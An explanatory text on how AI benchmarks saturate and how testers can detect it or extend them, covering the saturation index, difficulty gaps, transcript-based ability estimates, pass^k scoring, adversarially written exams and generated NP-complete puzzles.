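Akhtar and colleagues call a benchmark saturated when models are statistically tied near its ceiling, the highest score it allows in practice. They call it stagnated when the models are tied but still have room to improve, for example if five models all score about 40%. A new kind of model may later pull ahead, making the unchanged benchmark informative again.

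A tie well below 100% can also come from faults in the test. In SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real programming tasks, OpenAI found that many of the tasks models often failed had unit tests that rejected working solutions. The practical ceiling of such a benchmark is below 100%, and models may already have reached it.

A benchmark can still separate models that all score above human level. On the standard setup of ARC-AGI-3, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra both score well above the average human tester, but their scores differ by eleven points.

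Saturation may mean that models have mastered the task, or only that the test is too small to separate them. On a 30-item exam, a model that solves 99% of such problems will on average beat one that solves 96% by less than one item, although the weaker model makes four times as many mistakes. To tell which explanation is right, a tester needs evidence from outside the original items, such as results on a large set of new ones.

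### The saturation index

Akhtar and colleagues measure how tightly the top five models cluster. Let n be the number of items, and let s1 and s5 be the scores of the best and fifth-best models, as fractions. The calculation has four steps:

effective size = n^0.5

error of the gap = √[(s1(1 − s1) + s5(1 − s5)) / effective size]

R = (s1 − s5) / error of the gap

S = exp(−R²)

The error of the gap is its standard error, the typical amount by which chance alone would change the gap between the two scores. R therefore compares the observed gap with this noise. The index S is 1 when the first and fifth models have identical scores, and approaches 0 as the gap grows beyond the noise. Akhtar and colleagues call saturation very high when S is at least 0.9, high from 0.7, moderate from 0.3, low from 0.01 and very low below that.

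The effective size uses a square root, where ordinary statistics would use n itself. The 60 benchmarks range from a few dozen items to several hundred thousand. If n were used, the largest would have such small errors that they would hardly ever count as saturated. The square root reduces the influence of size, but it also discards most of the precision that a large test provides.

Suppose a benchmark has 400 items, the best model scores 92% and the fifth scores 89%. The two products in the second formula are 0.0736 and 0.0979, which sum to 0.1715. With an effective size of 20, the error of the gap is √(0.1715/20), or 0.093, so R is 0.03/0.093, about 0.32, and S is about 0.90. With all 400 items, the error is 0.021, R is 1.45 and S is about 0.12.

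| Effective size of a 400-item test | Error of the gap | R | S | Category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (size ignored) | 0.414 | 0.07 | 0.99 | very high |
| 20 (default) | 0.093 | 0.32 | 0.90 | very high |
| 400 (all items) | 0.021 | 1.45 | 0.12 | low |

The same scores on the same test can thus count as very high or low saturation, depending on a convention. When Akhtar and colleagues switched from the square root to the full number of items, only 11 of their 60 benchmarks (18.3%) stayed in the same category. Ignoring size altogether left 23.3% in place, and using the top three models instead of the top five left 48.3%. The order of the benchmarks changed much less, with rank correlations between 0.88 and 0.92, and most of the benchmarks that moved went to a neighbouring category. The index is therefore reasonable for deciding which of several benchmarks most needs replacing, but a single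 value can't establish whether a particular benchmark has stopped separating models.

The category names can also mislead in the other direction. At the usual 95% confidence level, two scores are distinguishable only if R exceeds 1.96, which corresponds to an S below about 0.02. In the example with all 400 items, R is 1.45, so the first and fifth models are still tied even though the category is "low".

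The formula also has no separate term for the ceiling. Akhtar and colleagues use the best observed score instead, so the best model is always at the ceiling. If the scores in the example were 40% and 37%, S would be 0.96, higher than for 92% and 89%, although most of the items would still be unsolved. A high index therefore shows that models are tied, and the tester has to look at the scores themselves to tell saturation from stagnation.

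A leaderboard total also omits which items each model solved. The formula treats the two models' results as independent, but both models answered the same items. A tester with item-by-item results can instead divide the lead by the square root of the number of items on which the models disagree, which gives the lead in standard errors. In the example, the leader solved 368 items and the fifth model 356, a lead of 12. If the leader alone solved 14 items and the fifth model alone solved 2, they disagree on 16, and the lead is 12/4, or three standard errors. If the counts are 40 and 28, the lead is about one and a half standard errors. The scores are identical in both cases, but the first leaves little doubt about which model is better on this kind of item.

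### What happened to 60 benchmarks

Akhtar and colleagues searched for benchmarks in 61 reports that major AI developers published between January 2022 and November 2025, and in widely cited research papers. They kept text-only benchmarks with adequate leaderboard data and added others to fill gaps, such as multilingual tests. Of the 60 benchmarks in the final set, 29 had high or very high saturation, including 14 with a saturation index of at least 0.9.

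The figure of nearly half depends on the square-root convention. For any given pair of scores, S falls as the effective size rises, so counting every item could only have lowered the total. The comparison between benchmarks would still hold under a different convention, and the study's main findings from that comparison concern the benchmarks' age, size and construction.

Among benchmarks less than two years old, 42.9% were saturated, compared with 54.5% of those more than five years old. This trend was not statistically significant on its own, but age was one of the two most consistent predictors when the researchers analysed all the factors together. The figure for young benchmarks is more useful to anyone planning a test, since more than two in five had saturated within two years. Popularity didn't seem to add anything, because benchmarks with more citations had higher indices but the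 link was no longer significant after allowing for age.

The other consistent predictor was size, with larger tests less saturated. Much of this follows from the formula for S. With scores of 92% and 89%, S is 0.95 for a test of 100 items, 0.90 for 400 and 0.59 for 10,000. The analysis would therefore have linked size to lower saturation even if models' scores were unrelated to test size. Building larger tests is still sound advice, because more items reveal smaller differences. But the support for it comes more from sampling theory than from this study, and larger tests help only if the additional items are hard enough.

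Tests written by experts were less saturated than crowdsourced ones of similar age, but the crowdsourced benchmarks were older on average, so it is hard to separate the effects of authorship and time. Akhtar and colleagues gave ARC-AGI and BIG-Bench Hard as examples of expert-made tests that had remained unsaturated despite long exposure. But expert design doesn't guarantee this. ARC-AGI-3, from the same foundation as the original ARC-AGI, lasted less than eight months with the adapted setup.

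Many benchmark designers keep their test items private so that the test lasts longer. The study detected no benefit from this, but only 4 of the 60 benchmarks were private, far too few to rule out a benefit. If two of those four were saturated, for example, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate among private benchmarks would run from 7% to 93%. A weak effect would still be plausible, because keeping items private stops a model from memorising the answers but not from learning to solve that kind of problem through RLVR on similar ones. A private test remains valuable as a check on memorisation, even if it saturates as quickly as a public one.

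Other supposed safeguards did no better. Benchmarks with open-ended answers were about as saturated as those with multiple-choice or other fixed answers, and template-generated items fared no differently from the rest. Multilingual benchmarks looked more durable than English-only ones, but they were also 16 months younger on average.

These comparisons all use one snapshot of public leaderboards, which may omit new models or mix different setups. Researchers would need to follow the same benchmarks over time to learn how long they keep separating models.

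### Gaps in difficulty

A single score also doesn't show how a test's items are spread between easy and hard. *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) examined this spread in 25 benchmarks. For most of them, 12 language models with 1.7 to 397 billion parameters attempted each item up to 32 times. For benchmarks that test models as agents, the study used published results from 15 to 66 models. It estimated each item's difficulty with the Rasch model, which places models and items on one scale, and then rescaled the difficulties within each benchmark to run from 0 to 1.

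They looked for coverage gaps, stretches of the difficulty scale with no items. If a benchmark has no items of difficulty 0.50 to 0.60, training that raises a model's success rate on problems in that range may not change its score.

Sun and colleagues proved that the largest gap sets an exact limit on what a benchmark can detect. Suppose a model's success rate rises by at least some fixed amount across a stretch of difficulty of width w, and the tester doesn't know where the stretch lies. If w is no larger than the largest gap, the improvement may fall inside it. Every item then has the same success rate before and after, so in that worst case no statistical test can detect the improvement more often than it raises false alarms, however many attempts the model makes at each item. If w is larger than the largest gap, the stretch must contain at least one item, and the tester can detect the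 change with enough attempts on each item.

This worst case is harsher than most real training because it requires a model to improve at difficulties inside the gap and not at all on items just outside it. Under the Rasch model, greater ability raises the chance of success on every item. If the scale from 0 to 1 covered ten units of ability, for instance, the largest gap in AIME 2024 would be 1.8 units wide. A model in the middle would be 0.9 units from the nearest items, and each of these would still provide 82% as much information about the model as an item whose difficulty equaled its ability. Real models improve less evenly than the Rasch model implies, so a gap can hide more improvement than this calculation suggests, but it will rarely hide all of it.

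Eight of the 25 benchmarks had a gap of at least a tenth of the scale. The table below shows some of the results. For comparison, its fourth column gives how large the largest gap would be on average if the same number of items were placed on the scale at random.

| Benchmark | Items | Largest gap | Expected at random | Five largest gaps together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 30 | 0.179 | 0.13 | 0.502 |
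| AIME 2026 | 30 | 0.119 | 0.13 | 0.507 |
| AMC 2023 | 40 | 0.217 | 0.10 | 0.539 |
| HumanEval | 164 | 0.165 | 0.03 | 0.423 |
| GPQA Diamond | 198 | 0.066 | 0.03 | 0.263 |
| BIG-Bench Hard, five objects | 250 | 0.128 | 0.02 | 0.332 |
| MATH-500 | 500 | 0.058 | 0.01 | 0.175 |
| ZebraLogic | 1,000 | 0.027 | 0.01 | 0.127 |

The gaps in the AIME exams are roughly what one would expect from tests with 30 items. They still matter because researchers often use these exams to track RLVR training, and five gaps cover about half of the scale. HumanEval's largest gap, by contrast, is about five times what random placement would produce, so its problems cluster at certain levels of difficulty, and its resolution is lower than one would expect from its number of items.

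Clustering can also distort comparisons between models. If most items are easy and two models differ mainly on hard ones, the benchmark will understate the difference. Sun and colleagues measured clustering by the average distance that items would have to move along the difficulty scale to be evenly spread. The distance was at least 0.10 for ten benchmarks and 0.164 for MATH-500. They also proved that the distortion has a limit, which depends on how quickly one model's lead over another changes with difficulty. If the lead changes at a rate of no more than 50 points over the full scale, the lead on MATH-500 could differ from the lead on an evenly spread test by up to 8 points, so a lead smaller than that could reverse.

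Sun and colleagues acknowledge that an even spread of difficulty is a sensible default only for a tester with no particular purpose. A benchmark for ranking the strongest models should consist mostly of hard items.

Sun and colleagues built BenchFill to close gaps in difficulty by rewriting existing items. It targets the midpoint of the largest gap and selects four existing items of about that difficulty. A language model, MiniMax-M2.7, writes four variants of each, with up to 16 other items and their difficulties as a guide. Another model checks whether the answers are right. BenchFill then runs the original test models on the variants and estimates each variant's difficulty from the models' success rates and known abilities. Variants close to the target become material for the next round. After at most eight rounds, BenchFill selects the variant closest to the target, and human experts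 review it.

On eight benchmarks, adding three such items reduced the combined width of the three largest gaps by 33% on average. Perfectly placed items would have reduced it by 35%, and a simpler search with the same budget reduced it by 18%. The chosen items had estimated difficulties within 0.01 of their targets. Fresh attempts would probably place them a little further away, because the search picks the closest of up to 128 estimates, and some will be close by luck. Sun and colleagues also released enlarged versions of four maths exams, including an AIME 2024 with 50 problems instead of 30.

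BenchFill adds items whose difficulty falls between that of two existing ones. This makes a test more precise for models within its range, but it doesn't make the hardest items harder. A benchmark with no large gaps in difficulty can still be saturated, because its scale is relative to its own items and a frontier model may be above all of them. For such a model, filling the gaps only adds problems that it will solve every time.

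### Comparing correct solutions

Models that answer every item correctly may still reach the answers in different ways. One may go directly to the solution, while another tries several wrong approaches and recovers. This difference is lost when each answer is marked only as correct or incorrect, but it can be seen in the transcript, which is the full record of a model's reasoning, messages and use of tools.

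In *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026), researchers at LASR Labs, the UK AI Security Institute and other institutions tested whether these records could replace the lost information. They simulated saturation with past models. For each half-year, they took seven or eight models from the previous half-year as references and treated an item as saturated if the three strongest references all solved it. They then tried to predict the ability of eight newer models from correct transcripts on the saturated items alone, and measured true ability on the harder items, which the predictions never used. The main test covered 16 new models from late 2025 and early 2026, in science, mathematics, coding and computer security.

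The best method was pairwise judging, in which a language model reads two transcripts and judges which one shows more ability. The researchers converted these judgements into predictions using the reference models, whose abilities they already knew. The predictions had an average squared error of 0.26, a 5.3-fold reduction from the 1.37 of a baseline that used only the saturated scores. The error was 1.01 both for scoring each transcript separately and for a method based on numerical representations of the text, and 0.86 for a method based on simple features such as length. None of these three methods was significantly better than the baseline.

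In ordinary units, the typical error fell from about 1.2 to 0.5 on the ability scale, a factor of 2.3. An error of half a unit is still substantial, since it is the difference between scoring 50% and 62% on items that a model solves half the time. Pairwise judging can therefore detect a large step between generations, but it will often fail to rank close competitors. The baseline was also weak, because it gave every new model the average ability of the previous half-year's models. A forecaster who assumed continued progress would have done better, so part of the 5.3-fold gain may come from recognising that newer models are generally stronger.

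Pairwise judging worked best where models act as agents, reducing the squared error from 2.14 to 0.14 in coding and from 1.39 to 0.26 in computer security. The improvements in mathematics and science were not statistically significant, which limits the method's value for the reasoning tests that RLVR saturates fastest. When the researchers repeated the experiment for earlier periods, the method failed to beat the baseline in four of the ten mathematics and science cases.

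Hiding the models' reasoning roughly tripled the method's error in coding, computer security and science, and many companies don't release that reasoning. Even without it, the method's coding predictions beat the baseline for all six closed models in the test, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

Its worst failure came with the first reasoning models of early 2025. In mathematics, the squared error was 0.24 for three new models of the older kind but 6.20 for five reasoning models, which the judges placed between 2.1 and 3.0 units too low. Someone relying on the judges would have expected a reasoning model to have an even chance on problems it solved about nine times in ten or more. Removing the reasoning text from the transcripts reduced the error only to 3.37, so the unfamiliar style of that text was not the whole problem, and the relation between how a model writes and how able it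 is had changed.

This is a serious weakness for anyone who uses a benchmark to decide when a model needs stronger safeguards. The method works well when new models resemble old ones, but it underestimated a new kind of model just when mathematical ability rose sharply. An estimate from transcripts is a useful early indication, but a low estimate for a model trained in a new way should not reassure anyone.

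### Requiring success every time

A tester can also set a stricter standard on the same items, by asking whether a model succeeds on every attempt. This measure is pass^k, the chance that all of k attempts succeed. If a model makes n attempts and gets c right, the estimate is

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

with C as in the formula for pass@k. Suppose a model succeeds in 5 of 6 attempts. Its pass@1 is 0.83 and its pass@4 is 1, because any four of the attempts include a success. Only 5 of the 15 possible sets of four avoid the failure, so its pass^4 is 0.33.

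*We're launching Humanity's First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* (Kelly, 2026) announced a Google DeepMind test on 24 November. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) describes its 544 prompts, which people find easy. One asks how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The prompts form 136 families of four, each with an original and three close variants that, for example, rename things or change the layout of the picture. At least three of four human testers solved each original, and the testers' overall accuracy on the originals was 91%.

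The main score is family pass^4, which requires a model to succeed on all four attempts at each of the four prompts, or 16 attempts in total. The table shows some of the results, with 95% margins.

| Model | Pass@1 | Pass^4 on one prompt | Family pass^4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% (±1.5) | 97.5% (±1.6) | 92.4% (±4.3) |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% (±1.5) | 95.8% (±1.9) | 86.9% (±5.2) |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% (±1.5) | 95.6% (±1.9) | 85.8% (±5.8) |
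| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% (±1.7) | 93.8% (±2.2) | 80.5% (±6.4) |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% (±2.2) | 91.5% (±2.6) | 73.7% (±7.3) |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% (±2.6) | 87.8% (±3.0) | 63.0% (±7.6) |

GPT-6.2 Astra leads Claude Opus 5.5 by 6.6 points on pass@1 and by 29.4 on family pass^4. The margins of error also widen, so separation grows less than the point gap. If the two models' errors are independent, the lead rises from 4.3 standard errors to 6.6. Astra's lead over Gemini 4 Carbon rises from 1.9 standard errors to 3.0, which makes a doubtful difference clear. Its lead over GPT-6.2 Sol rises from 0.5 to 1.6, so the top two remain tied.

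Some of the benefit of such a test comes from making more attempts. If one model succeeds 99% of the time on each of 100 items and another succeeds 98% of the time, and each makes 16 attempts per item, their pass@1 scores differ by 1 point, while the shares of items on which they succeed all 16 times (pass^16) differ by about 13 points. Yet the two comparisons are almost equally reliable, with leads of 2.3 and 2.2 standard errors, because the stricter score increases the noise along with the difference. A tester who needs only a ranking could therefore average the same attempts. The better reason to use pass^k is that users whose software calls a model thousands of times need it to be right every time.

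Strict scoring also magnifies faults that have little to do with ability. Claude Opus 5.5 refused to answer in 1.6% of attempts, which lowered its family pass^4 by 4.4 points. Kelly and colleagues estimate that the automatic marker may also have wrongly rejected about 0.3% of all attempts. If such errors were spread evenly, a perfect model would fail nearly 5% of families. Errors in the answer key matter even more, because one wrong key makes a whole family impossible to pass. In one family, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, though they rarely failed the other three. That variant had passed a manual check, but testers should recheck any item with this pattern.

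Kelly and colleagues deliberately selected difficult prompts, keeping only those that had caused at least one failure among a panel of earlier models, so the results don't show how often models fail at simple tasks in everyday use. About three quarters of the wrong answers were errors in reading pictures. On the families for mathematics and step-by-step procedures, GPT-6.2 Astra reached 98.3% even under the strict standard, and two Gemini models reached 97.5%. Requiring repeated success has made room to compare models' vision, but strict scores on this kind of easy reasoning are already close to 100%.

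### An order of checks

Someone who has to decide whether a reasoning test is still informative can take the cheapest checks first:

1. Run the leading models in the same setup and save the result for every item. For each pair, divide the lead by the square root of the number of items on which the models disagree. A result above about 2 means that the test still separates them, whatever its average score.
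2. If the models are tied, look at how high they score. When they are tied well below 100%, examine the items that none of them solves and correct any faulty answer keys before concluding that the rest are too hard.
3. Find the items that the leading models solve only some of the time, and make more attempts on those. Report pass^k as well if the model's users need consistent answers.
4. If there are too few such items, compare transcripts for a provisional estimate of which model is stronger. Don't use them to rule out a jump in ability.
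5. Write a batch of new items of the same kind and difficulty. If the scores fall, the old ones had probably leaked or were too familiar. If they stay near the ceiling, the models have mastered this level, and the test needs harder items or graded scores that leave room above a correct answer.

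## Making harder problems by hand and by rule

People can write harder problems one at a time, or they can write a generator, a program that produces new problems of a chosen type and difficulty and usually comes with a verifier. Testers use both methods for adversarial scaling, which means making a test harder by creating or selecting tasks that current models fail.

### Writing until the model fails

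In 2019, researchers at Facebook and the University of North Carolina built Adversarial NLI by asking people to write problems that a model would get wrong. NLI stands for natural language inference, the task of deciding whether a passage supports a statement, contradicts it or leaves it open. Each writer received a passage and one of these three labels, and wrote a statement to fit the label. A model then labelled the statement. If the model was right, the writer tried again; otherwise, other people checked the writer's label, and the item joined the collection. The researchers trained a stronger model, partly on the new items, and ran further rounds against it. In September 2020, Facebook opened Dynabench, a website that also used this procedure for question answering, sentiment analysis and hate speech detection.

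A single failure is weak evidence that a question is hard, because models answer partly at random. Suppose writers submit 100 questions, and the model has a 90% chance of solving each of 90 of them and a 2% chance on each of the other ten. If the tester keeps every question that the model misses once, about 9 of the easy questions and 10 of the hard ones remain. The model would then score about 44% on a second attempt at those questions. Requiring two failures reduces that score to about 10%, and requiring three reduces it to about 3%.

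Selecting problems that a particular model fails also distorts rankings, because that model's score is artificially low and an equally able model with different weaknesses scores higher. To reduce this distortion, testers can use several models as filters or leave the filtering models out of the comparison.

Writers also have to submit more questions for each one accepted as models improve. They need two submissions when the model solves half of them, and fifty when it solves 98%.

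### Humanity's Last Exam and FrontierMath

Humanity's Last Exam, which the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI released in January 2025, applied this kind of filter to expert knowledge. Nearly 1,000 specialists wrote questions on more than a hundred subjects and tested them on several leading models, including GPT-4o and o1. A question with an exact short answer advanced to review only if every model missed it. The rule for multiple-choice questions was looser because models can guess the right answer. Expert reviewers then cut the set to 2,500 questions. The organisers offered $500,000 in prizes, or $200 per final question. That figure excludes the unpaid time of the many writers who won nothing.

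Leading models scored below 10% when the exam was released. Some of them had been used to filter out questions they could answer, which partly explains their low scores. DeepSeek-R1 is better evidence that the exam was hard, because it came out too late to be used in the filter and still scored only about 9%. The filter also favours questions with wrong answer keys, since a model that answers them correctly is marked wrong. Within two years, Artificial Analysis had put the exam on its legacy list.

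For FrontierMath, Epoch AI paid mathematicians to write unpublished problems. Each has an answer that a program can check and that a model is very unlikely to guess, such as a large whole number. The first three tiers contain 300 problems, from advanced undergraduate to research level, and Tier 4 has 50 harder ones. At a meeting in May 2025, Epoch AI offered mathematicians $7,500 for each new problem that o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, could not solve, which would come to $375,000 for 50 problems.

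Sixteen months later, GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of FrontierMath's 50 hardest problems, or 98%. Models beat the Zero Energy network, also made by experts, just as suddenly. Experts can write a test that is well beyond current models, but they can't control how long it stays that way. They must also know the answers, so fewer people can write such problems as models approach the level of specialists.

### New problems of the same difficulty

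Some testers replace the problems regularly instead. LiveCodeBench collects programming contest problems and their publication dates, so testers can score each model only on problems that appeared after its training data ended. MathArena tests models on mathematics competitions soon after they take place. Both reduce the chance that a model has seen the answers. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Nondeterministic Polynomial-time Problem Challenge* that people still have to do a good deal of curation to maintain such tests.

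Contest organisers try to keep their exams about equally hard for human entrants each year, so a model that has mastered last year's exam will probably do nearly as well on this year's. New problems lower its score only by removing any advantage it had from familiarity with the old ones.

*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh et al., 2025) noted that people did better on the 2025 AIME exam than on the 2024 one, which suggests that the 2025 exam was slightly easier. Models did worse on it. The most likely explanation is that some of the 2024 problems had leaked into the models' training data, but each exam has only 30 problems, so chance alone gives the difference between two scores a standard error of up to 13 percentage points. Replacing old problems with new ones makes scores more accurate, but testers still have to find harder problems once those scores are near 100%.

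### A generated problem, from draw to check

A generator can make new problems with little effort, and the tester can set their size. Yang and colleagues built a benchmark called NPPC from 25 generators, each for a different NP-complete problem. A problem is in the class NP if a program can check a proposed solution quickly, meaning in time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. The NP-complete problems are the hardest in NP. A quick method for any of them would give a quick method for every problem in NP, but nobody has found one that works on every instance.

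One of the 25 is 3SAT. An instance consists of variables that can be true or false, and clauses such as "x1 or not-x2 or x4". The solver must choose values that make at least one part of every clause true. NPPC's lowest level has five variables and five clauses. The generator guarantees that a solution exists. A common way to do this is to choose the values first, then draw clauses at random and keep only those the values satisfy.

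The model receives a description of the problem, one solved example and the new instance. It has to return a value for each variable, because it could guess a yes-or-no answer about whether a solution exists. The verifier substitutes the values and checks that every clause has at least one true part. At the highest level, with 80 variables and 80 clauses, this takes at most 240 lookups, although there are about 10^24 combinations of values. To make the problem larger, the tester only has to change the number of variables and the number of clauses.

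Yang and colleagues set four demands for what they call an "ever-scaling" test. It must be able to produce harder problems as models improve, and unlimited different problems at each level so that memorised answers are useless. A program must be able to check solutions efficiently at any problem size. The problems must also cover tasks that matter in practice, such as routing and allocating resources. NP-complete problems suit these demands because they are hard to solve but have solutions that are easy to check. Simpler problems are less suitable because a model with access to code could solve them by running a standard algorithm. Answers to many harder problems, such as finding the shortest possible route instead of one below a given length, can't be checked quickly.

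The main experiment used 12 of the problems at ten levels, with 90 instances per level. The table gives accuracy on 3SAT at five of those levels.

| Model | 5 variables | 25 | 40 | 60 | 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 100% | 98% | 91% | 64% | 13% |
| o3-mini | 93% | 77% | 71% | 30% | 12% |
| DeepSeek-V3 (March 2025) | 100% | 68% | 38% | 12% | 3% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 100% | 54% | 19% | 8% | 2% |
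| o1-mini | 92% | 81% | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 94% | 22% | 1% | 0% | 0% |

The middle columns separate the models well. DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet are tied at five variables but 72 points apart at 40. A fixed test of only the smallest instances would have looked saturated. The generator produced larger instances that showed the difference, without anyone writing a new question.

The low scores on the right are less informative than they look, because Yang and colleagues chose the sizes partly by testing models, aiming for success rates above 90% at the first level and below 10% at the last. Their summary that NPPC brings advanced models below 10% is a little too strong, since o3-mini still solved 28% of the largest bin-packing problems. All the models date from 2024 or early 2025, so the table shows how the size setting works but not where current models would fail.

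A larger instance of a problem can be harder for one model and easier for another. In one of the 12 problems, the solver must find a string, no longer than a given limit, that contains every string on a list. Between the fourth and eighth levels, o3-mini's accuracy fell from 89% to 1%, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet's rose from 51% to 88%, so which model ranks higher depends on the level tested. Yang and colleagues attribute Claude's result to its skill with long inputs, because the prompts at the top level exceed 50,000 tokens.

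### A hundred adjustable families

*REASONING GYM* (Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues, 2025) presents a wider library, built mainly for training models. It contains more than 100 generators, each with a verifier, for tasks that range from algebra and logic to small games. Some settings, such as the number of points in a graph, control difficulty. Others change the problem's structure or only its presentation, such as variable names.

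On the hard settings, o3-mini scored 63.5% and DeepSeek-R1 59.5%, compared with 41.5% for Llama 4 Maverick, the best model not specially trained to reason. Moving from easy to hard settings lowered o3-mini's accuracy by 71.9 points on code, 33.8 on graphs, 33.1 on geometry and 25.6 on algorithms. DeepSeek-R1's accuracy fell by similar amounts on code, graphs and algorithms, but by only 11.8 points on geometry. The code category contains just two generators, so the large drop there is weak evidence about programming in general.

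Stojanovski and colleagues concluded that the models' skills were shallow and that the models might be applying templates instead of reasoning. But the settings they used allow a simpler explanation of the results on many of the tasks.

| Task | Easy setting | Hard setting |
|---|---|---|
| Read a square grid of numbers in spiral order | 2–10 rows | 25–50 rows |
| Sort a list | 3–10 numbers | 50–100 numbers |
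| Solve a polynomial equation | degree 1–3, 2–4 terms | degree 2–3, 3–4 terms |
| Colour a graph so that neighbours differ | 10 points, 3 colours | 10–20 points, 4 colours |
| Split a string into palindromes | 5–15 letters | 5–15 letters |

The hard setting makes the first two tasks longer, but the method stays the same. A grid with 10 rows has 100 numbers and one with 50 rows has 2,500. A model that copies each number correctly 99.9% of the time, independently of the others, will get the whole small grid right in 90% of attempts and the whole large one in 8%, although its skill is the same. In graph colouring, the hard setting adds points but also a fourth colour, which makes any given graph easier to colour. The palindrome task doesn't change. Testers therefore need to check each generator's "hard" label against models' results, as they would when estimating the difficulty of handwritten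 items.

### Why a large instance can be easy

A generator of NP-complete problems may not stay hard enough, even though its size setting has no upper limit. NP-completeness concerns the worst instances of each size, but a generator draws instances from some distribution, and nearly all of them may be easy.

For random 3SAT, researchers know roughly where the hard instances are. *Can Large Language Models Reason?* (2024) describes three regions, set by the number of clauses per variable. With few clauses, almost any instance has many solutions and a program soon finds one. With very many, there is usually no solution and the contradictions are easy to find. The hard instances lie near 4.27 clauses per variable, where a random instance is about equally likely to have a solution or none. In *Satisfiability Solving with LLMs* (2026), Zhang, Chen and Chen ran a standard solver on 75-variable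 instances and found that the number of choices it had to try peaked close to this ratio.

NPPC's instances have exactly one clause per variable at every level, far inside the easy region. A random choice of values satisfies any one clause with probability 7/8, because only one of the eight combinations of values for its three variables makes it false. At NPPC's highest level, which has 80 variables and 80 clauses, a random choice satisfies every clause with probability of about (7/8)^80, or one in 44,000, so a program that guesses blindly and checks each guess would solve a typical instance in well under a second. At 4.26 clauses per variable, the same 80 variables would have 341 clauses, and the chance would be about one in 6 × 10^19.

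The low scores of the 2025 models still show that, without code, those models could not reliably keep track of 80 clauses. But the test measured careful bookkeeping on a loosely constrained problem, and NP-completeness does not guarantee that such a test will stay hard.

With code, a model can avoid the bookkeeping. Yang and colleagues did not test this, but argued that tools would not defeat NPPC because no tool solves every NP-complete instance quickly. That is true of the worst cases but offers little protection at the benchmark's problem sizes. Zhang and colleagues note that modern solvers handle many large 3SAT instances efficiently. In one of NPPC's number puzzles, the model must find a whole number below a given limit whose square leaves a given remainder when divided by another given number. The values go up to 3 million at the top level, so a computer can try every candidate in about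 a second.

A tester could enlarge the instances until standard solvers fail too. The test would then measure whether a model can choose or write a better algorithm, which is worth measuring but differs from the ability in the table. If no known method can solve the instances, every model scores zero and the test can't be used to compare them.

The form of a question also affects how well it tests reasoning. Zhang and colleagues asked 12 models, including GPT-5, whether 3SAT instances had a solution. Many models scored well by calling nearly every instance solvable, which is usually right when there are few clauses. The researchers then built pairs of almost identical instances, one with a solution and one without, and gave credit only when a model judged both correctly. A model that always answers "solvable" gets half of the individual questions right but none of the pairs. On this measure,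 performance fell sharply as the number of variables rose, and the models showed very limited ability beyond about 25 variables. A generator can produce such pairs automatically, whereas a person would have to construct each one by hand.

### Hard or merely long

The best-known argument over what large generated puzzles measure began in June 2025, when Shojaee and colleagues at Apple tested reasoning models on four puzzles of adjustable size. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of n disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. This takes at least 2^n − 1 moves. In River Crossing, actors, each with a personal agent, must cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is also present. The other two puzzles involved swapping checkers and rearranging stacks of blocks.

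Each model had up to 64,000 tokens and made 25 attempts at each size. Accuracy declined as the puzzles grew, then fell to nearly zero at a size that differed between models. As models approached that size, they wrote less reasoning, although they had plenty of tokens left. Even when the prompt contained the algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi, the models failed at about the same size. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models had not developed a general ability to solve planning problems.

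Lawsen (2025) blamed the design of the experiment in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply written largely by the model Claude Opus. His clearest point concerned River Crossing, which has no solution for six or more pairs when the boat has three seats. The experiment included such cases and counted them as failures. This error in the answer key made the results for those sizes meaningless.

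Lawsen also argued that the Tower of Hanoi measured whether models would write out long lists. Some models stopped partway and said that the pattern continued. The full list for 15 disks has 32,767 moves. When he asked instead for a program that prints the moves, several models wrote a correct one in under 5,000 tokens, though he ran only a few trials. This shows that the models knew the method, but it is weak evidence of planning because the program is a standard textbook exercise.

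The limit on output length explains less of the models' failure than Lawsen first thought. At his estimate of 10 tokens per move, a model could list the moves for 12 disks within 64,000 tokens, but most models failed before nine disks, where the list needs about 5,000. He acknowledged this gap and suggested that the models misjudged how much space they had. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) later set a limit of 30,000 tokens and no output reached it, which also suggests that output limits were not the main cause of failure.

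Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, tried to avoid long answers by asking Gemini 2.5 Pro for a few moves at a time, starting each new request from the position it had reached. The model still began to fail at around eight disks. Two copies of the model working together did worse, and often moved disks back and forth without progress.

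Length still has some effect when requests are short, because the model must still make every move correctly. If it gets each move right 99.9% of the time, it will complete 77% of puzzles with 8 disks, 36% with 10 and 2% with 12. On a graph this looks like a sudden collapse, even though the error rate per move is constant. The actual results were worse than a constant error rate would predict. Claude 3.7 Sonnet made more than 100 correct moves with 10 disks, but went wrong before move 50 with 12. Something about the larger puzzle other than the number of moves made the model less reliable from early on.

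The River Crossing results are more useful to a test designer. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues repeated the puzzle with only solvable versions. Gemini 2.5 Pro reliably solved it for 100 pairs with a four-seat boat, but had most trouble with four or five pairs and three seats. With four seats, one pair can stay in the boat and take the others over one pair at a time. For 100 pairs, this takes 197 crossings but hardly any planning. With three seats and five pairs, nearly every crossing breaks a rule, and the solver has to search for the few that do not. As with 3SAT, the difficulty depends on how much room the constraints leave for a solution, and size alone predicts it poorly.

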